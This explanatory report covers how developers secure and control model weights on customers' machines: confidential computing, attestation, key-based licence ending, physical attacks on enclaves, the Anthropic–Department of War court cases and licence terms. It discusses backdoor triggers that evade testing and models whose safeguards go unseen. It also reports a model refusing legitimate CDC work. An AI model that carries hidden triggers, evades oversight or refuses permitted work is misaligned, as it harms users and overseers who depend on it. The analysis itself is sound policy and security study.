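### How confidential computing protects the weights

A developer can encrypt weights while they are stored on a disk or sent over a network, but inference requires decrypted weights. Methods for computing on encrypted weights were still far too slow for large models in 2025, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. The machine therefore has to decrypt the weights somewhere that its owner can't read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design does this roughly as follows.

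1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the key in a key server, which releases keys only under fixed rules. The encrypted file is useless without the key, so it can sit on the customer's disks.
2. The customer's machine starts a loading program in a protected area of memory. The hardware stops all other software from reading that area, including the operating system, and disables the debugging tools that engineers normally use to watch a program run.
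3. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the loading program and of the software with which the machine started. Any change to the program gives a different fingerprint. The hardware signs the result, and this signed report is the attestation. It also contains a new public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message that only the protected program can read.
4. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those the developer has approved. If they match, the server encrypts the key to the weights with the new public key and sends it. The customer may control the network and record this message, but can't read it.
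5. The loading program recovers the key and decrypts the weights inside protected memory. The model can now answer requests.

If a customer rewrites the loading program to also save the decrypted weights to disk, the program's fingerprint changes. The key server then doesn't release the key, and the customer has only an encrypted file.

It is better if the developer, the cloud company and the customer can all read the loading program's code, since each worries about a different leak. The developer wants to know that the program doesn't export weights, and the customer that it doesn't export prompts. Each party can also build the program from the code and check that the result matches the one on the machine.

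AI chips complicate the process because the weights have to travel to them from a separate main processor. Some newer chips, starting with NVIDIA's H100, can receive encrypted data and decrypt it internally. Engineers can attach a chip without that feature to the protected area, but the data then travels between them unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this setup isn't completely secure. Large models also run on several AI chips at once, and their paper doesn't examine the connections between chips.

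Someone must also be able to check the hardware's signature. Google's connected appliance relies on an Intel attestation service, and the customer needs its own Intel subscription. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced that Google's cloud customers can now have Intel independently check a machine before it receives any keys. This makes the developer less dependent on the operator's honesty but more dependent on the chip maker's. An attacker who obtained the secret signing key could forge an attestation report for any program.

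AWS built its Nitro hardware with similar aims. According to AWSInsider (2024), one is to let customers run a model while keeping its weights out of reach of their own users and software. In an AWS tutorial that uses a public model, only a protected program with a valid attestation can get the key. The tutorial's small setup has no AI chips, so it demonstrates the principle rather than a system for serving Claude. The exact procedure for Claude's weights in an AI Factory isn't public.

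### Ending a licence by withholding a key

A developer could also use key release to end a customer's licence. If the contract expires, the developer sets its key server to stop releasing the key. The encrypted file stays in the customer's building, but the machine can't load the model the next time it restarts.

This can take a long time, since a well-run server may go months without a restart. To stop the model sooner, the developer can write the loading program to require new permission every hour or day, and to erase the weights if permission doesn't come. The customer can't remove this rule without changing the fingerprint.

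Google's connected product already has most of this machinery. If Google ended the heartbeat for one customer, that customer's model would stop after about half an hour. But Google describes the heartbeat as a security check and doesn't mention expired licences or unpaid bills, so the description isn't evidence that Google uses remote shutdown to enforce contracts.

An air gap breaks the scheme because the machine can't contact a key server. The supplier could store a key with an expiry date in the machine, but the program would need a clock that the customer can't turn back. Or a courier could bring a new key every few months, and the licence would end when the deliveries stopped. The public announcements about air-gapped Gemini don't reveal whether it uses either method, or whether a copy ever expires.

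There is also a conflict between stopping a model and protecting it from theft. Developers can keep the key in three places:

- With a cloud company's key service, which is convenient. But the cloud company could technically use the key, and so could an attacker who took over the developer's cloud account.
- On the developer's own key server. This removes the cloud company's access, but the developer has to build a very secure server and connect it to the customer's machine over an outside network.
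- Inside the protected area itself, so that the key never leaves it.

The third option gives a thief the fewest openings, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the most dangerous models effectively require it. But if the key is already inside the customer's machine, the developer cannot withhold it. The developer would have to rely on a separate rule in the loading program, which has the same clock problem when the machine has no connection.

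This option might also explain Driggers's vanishing model. Some protected areas have no permanent storage of their own, so they can hold the key only in memory, while the power is on. A power cut would destroy the key and leave an encrypted file that nobody on site could read. This is only a guess about the Cirrascale appliance, but it fits the description.

### Can the customer break the seal?

In 2025 academic researchers showed that attackers with physical access could defeat several of these systems. Three of the attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, used cheap equipment to break protections in processors from Intel or AMD. TEE.fail also undermined attestation for NVIDIA's AI chips. Intel and AMD replied that these features are not meant to stop physical attacks.

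That is a reasonable answer for a cloud data centre, where guards keep strangers away from the machines and the main danger is a hostile program or a dishonest administrator. It is much less reassuring on a customer's premises, where the developer wants protection from the customer, who can have unlimited, private physical access to the machine.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic had listed physical access among the risks before these attacks became public. They also quote the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, whose modest goal is to make an attack not "economically or logically viable". By that standard, the protection a machine needs depends on what it holds, so safeguards that are good enough for a company's payroll data may be too weak for the weights of a leading model.

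RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the attacker that a system should withstand. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professionals who look for easy targets, and level 3 criminal groups and insiders. Level 4 should stop ordinary operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should stop those states' highest-priority operations. RAND recommends the top two levels for models with dangerous abilities.

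RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for levels 4 and 5 where it is available. Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise its three conditions: the protected area must resist physical attacks, the key must be created inside that area and stay there, and the code must have passed an audit showing that it doesn't leak the weights. A chip whose maker excludes physical attacks doesn't meet the first condition by itself. A supplier could add locked cages, alarms and its own guards, or a casing that destroys the key when someone opens it. Driggers's description of a machine that turns itself off suggests a defence of this kind, but neither Cirrascale nor Google has published test results for it.

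The weights can also be exposed without a physical attack. If researchers find a flaw in an old version of the loading program, a customer that has kept that version can run it again and request the key. To prevent this, the developer has to remove that version's fingerprint from its approved list, which it can't do remotely on an air-gapped machine. A customer could also copy the encrypted weights and read them years later if the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption. Even if the weights are out of date by then, the dangerous knowledge in them might still be usable.

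Developers can set rules for the sites where their models run, but they publish little about those rules. Amazon says AWS meets Anthropic's security requirements for AI Factories but doesn't list them. According to a TechCrunch report cited by Infobae, the newest version of AWS's hardware, Nitro v7, was one reason Anthropic agreed to let Claude run outside its usual environments. In 2023, the security firm NCC Group examined AWS's claims about operator access. Its review is useful evidence about the design, but it predates Nitro v7 and covered access by AWS staff, not an attack by the building's owner.

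Google has published more of its rules for connected Gemini, including those on the certified server, the technician's visit and the heartbeat. These rules would make it hard for a customer to install the model on a machine of its choice. They don't indicate how long a skilled team with physical access would need to break into the certified machine.

Whether the seal is good enough therefore depends on the customer. A bank with a contract, a regulator and a reputation to protect has little reason to attack a server that it can use legally. An intelligence service might think a leading model's weights were worth years of work, and it could reach them through the bank's building without the bank knowing. Each new site gives such an attacker another place to try. AWS has some advantage over the supplier of an unattended appliance because its own staff run the machines and may notice a missing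 server, but the customer still controls who enters the building.

### What the seal leaves uncontrolled

Even if the weights were perfectly sealed, the developer would have less control than it has on its own servers, because it would usually know very little about what the model is doing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that hiding the weights from the customer and hiding the prompts from the developer are independent choices. A developer could seal the weights and still receive a copy of every prompt. But customers buy these products largely for privacy, so the products usually hide both.

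A developer can build a filter into the sealed software. If the fingerprint covers the filter, the customer can't remove the filter and still get the key. This is an advantage over giving the customer the weights. The developer can also block requests without seeing them.

But filters miss things, and a developer usually fixes them by studying what got through, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. AWS could presumably install such a fix in an AI Factory through the management link. An air-gapped machine would keep the old filter until the next delivery, and the developer might never learn that anyone there had gotten past it.

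The seal also can't keep a customer from training an imitation on the model's answers, because the customer is paying to receive those answers. Anthropic could find the fraudulent accounts that were imitating Claude because their requests went through its service. Cirrascale offers its appliance at a flat price with unlimited use, and when the machine is air-gapped, nobody outside can count the questions. The contract may forbid imitation, but the developer would need another way to detect it.

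Sealing can therefore protect weights from copying, at least by customers who lack the skill or motive for a physical attack, but it doesn't by itself control how customers use the model. Attestation shows the developer which program is running. A bank looking for fraud and a criminal group planning it could both pass the check by running the same approved program on the same type of certified server.

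## What can the developer still do to a copy on a classified network?

AWS and Google have published little about what they can do to a model once the machine running it is in a customer's building. Much more is public about Claude on the US military's networks, because Anthropic and the Department of War (the Department of Defense's name for itself since September 2025) spent most of 2026 in court. The government argued at first that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. In reply, Anthropic's executives described under oath what the company can and can't do to a copy on those networks. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on August 27, 2026, includes most of their evidence.

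### How the dispute began

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department began using Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic makes for national security customers and delivers through partners' platforms. The Department trusted Anthropic then. It gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

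That autumn the Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Department's terms, and Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems.

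Hegseth formally applied the label on March 3 under two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It challenged one decision before Judge Lin in California and the other before the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Congress lets only the D.C. Circuit review decisions under the second law.

### What is left of Claude's safeguards on Claude Gov

Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training it to follow human values and intentions, running safeguards that monitor for harmful activity in real time, and making users agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov has a weaker version of this system.

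| Protection | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Shapes what the model will and won't do | Still shapes the model, which Anthropic tailors to government work |
| Real-time safeguards | Detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene | Record a risk score for prompts but can't intervene; Anthropic can't see the scores |
| Usage policy | Bans a longer list of uses | Bans fewer uses, and Anthropic can enforce it only as a contract |

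Training is the only one of these protections that can still affect an answer on Claude Gov, because learned refusals are in the weights and work without a connection to Anthropic.

Such refusals can get in the way of legitimate government work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Training or a filter could have caused the refusals. When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with the government and partner companies to make the model usable for the CDC. The incident suggests why national security customers would want a separate version.

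The monitoring software on Claude Gov records how risky a prompt looks, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't read the results. If a Claude Gov user found a way around the model's training, Anthropic couldn't install a new filter as it did for Fable 5, and it probably wouldn't hear about the problem.

In January 2026, the usage policy for the Department's suppliers already allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. But Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing those bans and can't directly see how the Department uses the model.

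In practice, Anthropic has to ask how Claude is being used on a classified network. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, an Anthropic executive reportedly raised concerns about Claude's role in the operation with Palantir, a defence contractor. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) traces this account to media reports that Anthropic gave the court. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Department before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. The Department nevertheless took the question as a reason to doubt that Claude would keep working.

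### Anthropic's sworn account of a running copy

In sworn declarations to the district court, Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, said that Anthropic's only role in a deployment is to provide the model to the Department or one of its main contractors. They said the company can't access, alter or shut down the model after that, or see the Department's prompts. Anthropic also told the D.C. Circuit that it had no back door or remote "kill switch".

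The declarations describe a deployed model as static, since use doesn't change its weights. Anthropic says it can't change one function of Claude and leave the rest alone, as a company can with a small patch to ordinary software, and has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. This claim is about the weights. The serving software around them can still be patched, but on these networks the cloud company or the contractor presumably does that.

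A new version of Claude reaches the Department's systems in four steps.

1. Anthropic trains the model and provides it.
2. The Department and outside cloud companies test its security.
3. They also test its behaviour, using prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its answers with those of people and with baselines for the model.
4. If the Department approves the new model, it replaces the old one.

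Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests and only responds to the Department's feedback and requests. So Anthropic can offer an update but can't install it, and the Department can keep its current version.

There is good reason to believe this account, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in appearing harmless. The Department and its contractors operate the systems, so the government could have contradicted it. The Department also audited its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions and didn't claim to have found any. By the summer, it no longer argued that Anthropic could interfere with a running copy. Lin therefore called the lack of access undisputed, meaning that Anthropic gave evidence and the government offered none against it. No independent engineer inspected the systems for her.

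The account also leaves out the cloud companies. A company that runs the machines can presumably stop a model on them, as AWS did with Fable 5 on Bedrock. This seems unlikely on a classified network, because the company would have to act against the wishes of its government customer, but the obstacle would be legal and commercial, not technical.

Earlier classified deployments seem to divide control in a similar way. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud with no internet connection for US intelligence agencies. Microsoft described that copy as static too, because it could read users' files but didn't learn from them. Microsoft, rather than OpenAI, ran the service, which may be why the National Law Review calls Anthropic the first frontier AI company to deploy models on classified government networks.

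In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The laboratory later moved Venado to a classified network. OpenAI can probably do even less to that copy than to GPT-4 on Microsoft's cloud, because it runs on the government's own supercomputer. But public information about both deployments comes mainly from announcements and interviews, which are weaker evidence than sworn statements that an opponent had a chance to challenge.

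### How the government's argument changed

The government's case against Anthropic began with a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the company's contract. He dated it March 2, three days after Hegseth publicly announced the result.

Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Department had crossed one of its red lines. He did not explain how this would work technically, and the government never did.

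He also warned of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. This can't happen to a static copy, because Anthropic can't add anything to it. A static copy does go out of date as the world changes, which is a reason to want new versions.

Michael's description of Claude as a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors is harder to dismiss, because nobody can yet tell from a large model's weights everything it might do. But the same is true of other companies' models, and the government conceded in court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than theirs.

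The memo also accused Anthropic of demanding an "approval role" in operational decisions. Michael later said this referred to a December 2025 meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. This would have been a contractual duty that a commander might well find intolerable, but Claude would have kept running if the Department had ignored it.

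On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. The government said in later filings that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern". The Department now feared that Anthropic would "poison" a future version by secretly building in unwanted behaviour.

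Lin took the change as a sign that the official reasons were a pretext. The change also made the argument technically sounder, since Anthropic clearly does decide how to train the next version.

### Two laws and two rulings

Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The law, Section 3252, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. She read this as aimed at hidden attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and put them in a contract. The Department tests each new version of the model and decides when to deploy it, and the government gave no evidence that these tests would miss anything. Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for its public criticism.

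Months earlier, on April 8, the D.C. Circuit had declined to suspend the second designation while the case continued. Its *Order* (2026) directed both sides to explain how Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" the models or their updates were delivered. The court noted that the Department relied on Anthropic for regular updates to a model with built-in safeguards against uses that Anthropic considers harmful.

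On September 25 the court upheld that designation by two votes to one. The law it applied, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that a person can manipulate a product without any bad motive. Anthropic had acknowledged that it encodes restrictions into Claude to prevent certain tasks, according to an Associated Press report in myMotherLode, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority counted this as manipulating the model's design and operation. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant under the Act.

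The majority also answered Anthropic's evidence that it had no kill switch, reasoning that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version and that the Department can't rely on AI that stays "trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion. The Mondaq article *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* concludes from this that training can constrain the Department's operations even if the developer has no access after deployment.

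According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), two incidents persuaded the majority that the fear was reasonable. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had cited its terms of use in objecting to a possible military operation. The agency was presumably the CDC. If so, the refusal is weak evidence about Claude Gov, because the CDC was using the commercial model and Anthropic helped fix the problem. It still shows that a developer's choices can stop a model from doing lawful government work even when no one intends to harm the government.

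Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws to different powers. Lin found that Anthropic can't do anything to a copy after delivery, while the D.C. Circuit based its decision on what Anthropic builds into a model before delivery. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under Section 3252, because words in that section such as "adversary" and "subvert" suggest hostility in a way that "any person" and "manipulate," in the law the D.C. Circuit applied, don't.

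The two courts still disagree about more than the wording of the laws. Lin considered future versions and thought, on the evidence she had, that the Department's tests and its control over deployment adequately addressed them. The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the Department's dependence on new versions. Lin also found that the government imposed the ban to retaliate for Anthropic's speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Department acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term.

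Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's decision. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covers only acts that are deliberately subversive and deceptive. In her view, Congress didn't intend the law to apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

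The majority's reading seems to have no clear limit. The National Law Review points out that an online software company can cut off a customer that doesn't pay, and that any developer who sends out updates can change how a program works. The government could now call either a supply chain risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower set of threats. Henderson's reading seems to better fit a list that begins with sabotage. But the majority describes the technology correctly, since training determines what a model will refuse to do, whether or not that counts as manipulation.

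On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had extended a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on November 18, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided on the request by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, noting that it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

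For now, the Department can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, but Lin's injunction still protects Anthropic from the government-wide ban. The Department expected to need months to manage without Claude, and had originally allowed 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### How much power does the next version give the developer?

Suppose Anthropic decided that Claude should never help select targets for an autonomous weapon. It couldn't add this rule to the copies the Department already had, but it could train the next version to refuse, and that version would refuse even on an air-gapped network.

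The Department would probably discover a restriction in a new version before deploying it, because it tests new models on the kinds of tasks it wants them for. It could then reject the new version and keep the old one. An open restriction therefore gives the developer bargaining power, but how much depends on how badly the Department wants the new version's improvements.

The customer may badly want the developer's new models. In April 2026, a few weeks after the designation, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model with unusually strong hacking abilities. News reports in the court record said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. Lin thought this was inconsistent with a real fear that Anthropic was a saboteur. It also supports the D.C. Circuit's point about amber, because government agencies still wanted Anthropic's newest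 model while the government was trying to drop the company.

A hidden restriction would be harder to deal with. A developer could, in principle, train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase or situation appeared. Suppose the trigger appears in one out of every million realistic prompts and the Department tries 10,000 of them. The chance that at least one test contains the trigger is 1 − (1 − 10^-6)^10,000, or about 1%. Testers can improve their odds by choosing prompts carefully, but *Project Greenhouse*, the paper on sovereign AI, is right that tests can't prove a model has no backdoor. This is consistent with Lin's finding, which was only that the government had given no evidence that the tests were inadequate.

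There is no evidence that Anthropic has built such a trigger into Claude or planned to. A secret trigger would also be a strange choice for a company that had publicly announced its two restrictions and offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

Training is a poor tool for vetoing a particular military decision, because the developer has to make its choices before delivery, without knowing which operations the customer will carry out. If Anthropic learned that the Department was about to use Claude in a way the company had forbidden, it could complain or go to court, but the copy would keep working. Hegseth had accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions. A developer that hosts its own model can come close to having such a veto, but Anthropic did not have one over Claude Gov.

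A developer can still influence its model through training, even if the Department changes suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Department had many other companies to choose from, and some may accept every lawful use. Each still decides how to train its next model, and the Department can't fully inspect the result. The Department could depend less on any one developer by keeping several models ready. It could also train its own model, but that would be far more expensive and would probably produce a weaker one.

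## Can a contract limit how a customer uses a copy it holds?

Anthropic's two bans on uses of Claude Gov depended on a contract because the company could neither see nor block what the Department of War did with the model. A developer that sells its weights to private customers has the same problem. A contract can still limit what a customer does, but only if the developer can find out about a breach and has a remedy that matters to the customer.

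### Finding out about a breach

Suppose an insurer licenses a model's weights for three years, to read claims on four servers in one data centre. The insurer can read and copy the weights, so no technical barrier stops it from breaking those terms.

| Term | How the developer might learn of a breach | What it could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted uses | Whistleblowers, news reports, the customer's own publications | Demand that the use stop, end the licence, sue |
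| Place | An audit, or a tip from someone at the other site | The same, perhaps in a foreign court |
| Number of copies | An audit | Charge for the extra copies, or sue |
| Audit | The customer refuses or delays | Treat the refusal as a breach |
| Return or deletion at the end | A missing certificate of deletion, or signs of the model in a later product | Ask a court to order deletion, or sue for damages |

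Software companies have long used audits to count how many copies a customer has installed. Audits work less well for model weights. An auditor can count four servers in a rack, but the trillion-weight model from the earlier example fits on one data drive, which a customer could hide elsewhere. A certificate of deletion has the same weakness, since a customer can sign one and still keep a copy.

Forbidden uses are even harder to find. A customer could screen job applicants at night on the same servers it uses to read claims during the day, and the only record would be in logs that the customer keeps and can delete.

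If the developer does discover a breach, the usual remedy is damages, which compensate it for its own loss. For an extra copy, that loss is roughly the unpaid licence fee. But when a customer uses a model for illegal surveillance, the people under surveillance suffer most of the harm, and the developer may struggle to prove that it lost anything. It would probably do better to end the licence and ask a court to order the customer to stop. An insurer would almost certainly obey such an order, but a criminal group that obtained the weights would not.

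### Licences for hosted, private and open models

Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms forbid customers to use its hosted service "to build a competing product or service" and let Anthropic suspend a customer that it reasonably believes is breaking the rules. Anthropic can often detect a breach in its own records and close the account itself, so it rarely needs a court.

The French developer Mistral relies much more on the law. It published the weights of Mistral Large 2 in 2024 for research and non-commercial use, and a company that wants to run the model on its own machines for business has to buy a commercial licence. Paying and non-paying users have the same file, so Mistral can enforce these terms only if someone notices that a company is using the model for business without paying.

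Cohere, a Canadian developer, published its Command A model in 2025 on similar non-commercial terms. It also sells private deployments on customers' own machines and advertises that it can't see their data. This appeals to a bank, but it means Cohere relies on the bank to obey any limits on use. Both companies negotiate their larger commercial contracts privately, so outsiders can't compare the audit and deletion terms.

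Meta's licence for Llama 4, whose weights anyone can download, limits who may use the models and how. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission, and companies based in the European Union get no rights to the models that handle images. A separate policy bans some uses, including military ones, though Meta has made exceptions for the US government and some allies. If a user breaks the terms, Meta may end the licence, and the user must then "delete and cease use of" the model.

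In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at an institute of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an older Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta replied that any such use was unauthorised, but it could not make anyone in China delete the file. The breach came to light because the researchers had published a paper about it.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence that sets no limits on use. A company that uses the model for a weapon doesn't breach the licence, although it may break a law. The licence gives everyone a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence, and mainly requires people to keep certain notices when they pass the work on. OpenAI also asks users to obey the law in a short usage policy.

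The difference between the Llama and Apache licences matters mostly to companies that have lawyers. A European manufacturer may avoid Llama 4 because of its terms, while someone intending to commit fraud can use a model under either licence. Licences like Meta's therefore affect who uses a model, but they have the least effect on the people their bans are aimed at.

Copyright may not protect weights at all, since an automatic process produces them. If it doesn't, the developer must rely on its contract, which normally binds only those who agreed to it. Someone who got the file from a friend could argue that they never agreed.

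### Disabling a copy during a dispute

Suppose the insurer stops paying because it thinks the model is faulty. If the developer has built in a remote switch, may it use the switch before a court decides who is right?

Some American software suppliers have remotely disabled copies held by their customers. In 1990 Logisticon dialled into the computers of Revlon, the cosmetics company, during a payment dispute and disabled its warehouse software. Shipments from Revlon's distribution centres stopped for about three days. Revlon sued, but the companies settled before a court ruled. In 1991, in *American Computer Trust Leasing v. Jack Farrell Implement*, a federal court in Minnesota sided with a supplier that had remotely switched off software used by farm-equipment dealers. The dealers hadn't paid, and their contract let the supplier stop service if they defaulted.

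A supplier that disables a customer's software without clear permission in the contract risks a claim for the customer's losses. It may also break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, which prohibits intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation.

The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, a model law that its drafters finished in 1999, allowed a supplier to disable software remotely for breach only if the customer had separately agreed to it and received 15 days' notice, and never where the supplier had reason to expect serious harm to public safety. Customers objected, and in 2002 the drafters amended the model law to ban the practice. Only Virginia and Maryland adopted the act, so most states have no special rule. The act was more lenient towards software that stops when an agreed licence period ends. A sealed model whose key expires on a date in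 the contract is closer to that case than to Logisticon's.

A developer that hosts a model can stop a customer's use by refusing further requests, without access to the customer's computers. When the customer holds a copy, the developer may have a legal right to restrict its use but no technical means of doing so. For example, Google's terms for Gemma 3, an open-weight model from 2025, reserve a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but Google has no way to restrict the use of a file on a disconnected computer.

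### Escrow

Customers worry that the supplier will go bankrupt or abandon the product. The software industry handles this risk with escrow, in which the supplier gives a neutral company a copy of its source code, the human-readable instructions from which it builds the program. The neutral company releases the code to the customer if an event listed in the contract happens, such as bankruptcy or the end of support.

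A customer that already holds the weights needs escrow less, because its copy will keep running if the developer disappears. It may still want the code and data for training a new version, although few customers could afford to use them. Escrow would help more with a sealed appliance, where the neutral company could hold a key to the weights and release it if the developer failed. But releasing the key could let the customer read the weights, and storing it with the neutral company would create another place it could be stolen from. A developer of a leading model might therefore refuse, or agree to release the key only to another sealed machine.

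American bankruptcy law gives customers some protection even without escrow. Since 1988, a customer that keeps paying has been able to keep using licensed intellectual property if a bankrupt supplier abandons the contract. The customer can also claim any material that an escrow agreement promised it, but it can't demand repairs or new versions from the supplier. For a hosted model, the right to keep using the software is of little use if nobody pays for the servers.

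### The military's demand for "any lawful use"

The US government has been trying to remove developers' limits from its contracts. In an AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by July 8.

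The argument for requiring only that the military obey the law is that elected officials and the law should decide what the military does, and a commander shouldn't have to consult a supplier's policy. The argument against it is that the law may permit things lawmakers would have forbidden had they foreseen AI. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives the example of personal data. The government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of any person's life. A ban on mass surveillance would cover this, but a promise to obey the law might not.

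Anthropic kept its two bans and lost the Department's business, and the courts later split over the dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI and Google all accepted some version of the Department's wording.

### The procurement clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, went further in a draft contract clause in March. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an "irrevocable" licence, for the length of the contract, to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose".

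A developer usually responds to a breach by withdrawing the licence, but an "irrevocable" licence would have ruled that out. The draft also barred the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but it didn't require the supplier to retrain the model. So a refusal that came from a filter would apparently have broken the contract, while one the model had learned in training could have stayed. Forbidden uses would also have been hard to find, because suppliers could have let staff read government prompts only where strictly necessary.

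The clause would also have overridden the terms of developers that hadn't signed the contract. Suppose a reseller offered the government a model whose developer bans surveillance. The reseller would have promised the government any lawful use, which the developer doesn't permit. GSA made the reseller responsible for the developer's compliance, so the reseller would have had to renegotiate with the developer or risk breaking one of its two contracts.

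After suppliers objected, GSA issued a new draft in June that dropped "any lawful Government purpose" and limited the licence to the purposes and scope of each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The draft also made clear that suppliers needn't disclose their weights.

GSA published the final clause on September 28, and it took effect on October 19. Suppliers keep their models, and the government gets a licence to use them, as Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains. But the clause overrides suppliers' commercial agreements where they conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). It could therefore override a developer's ban on a particular use if the ban conflicts with what the government has bought. The clause also lets the government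 suspend its use of a model "at any time", as FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reported.

GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its existing regulations, so it applies before formal rulemaking, which will follow. GSA planned to add it to its main catalogue of government-wide contracts from November 6, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

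This system is hard to apply to open weights because their developer may have no contract with anyone in the supply chain. PSC, a trade association for government contractors, said the June draft's plan to pass duties down to such developers was unworkable (PSC 2026). The final clause passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data, which a developer does not do when its published weights run on someone else's servers.

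When a contract ends, the supplier must delete government data and any weights it fine-tuned for the government, and document that it did. The government usually can't search the supplier's servers to check. A developer has the same problem with a copy held by a customer.

### Using the model's location as a limit

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Department on February 27, the day Hegseth announced the measures against Anthropic. The contract allows "all lawful purposes". But according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the models run only in the cloud, not on "edge devices", meaning machines in the field such as drones. OpenAI operates the safeguards, can update the classifiers that check for forbidden uses, and keeps staff with security clearances involved.

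This choice of location has some of the same effect as a ban on autonomous weapons. A drone that must act alone when an enemy jams its radio needs a model on board. If the Department has no copy it can install, it can't build that drone with OpenAI's model, whatever its lawyers think the contract permits. OpenAI doesn't have to read prompts or prove a breach to prevent this. On paper, the agreement also gives OpenAI more control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov.

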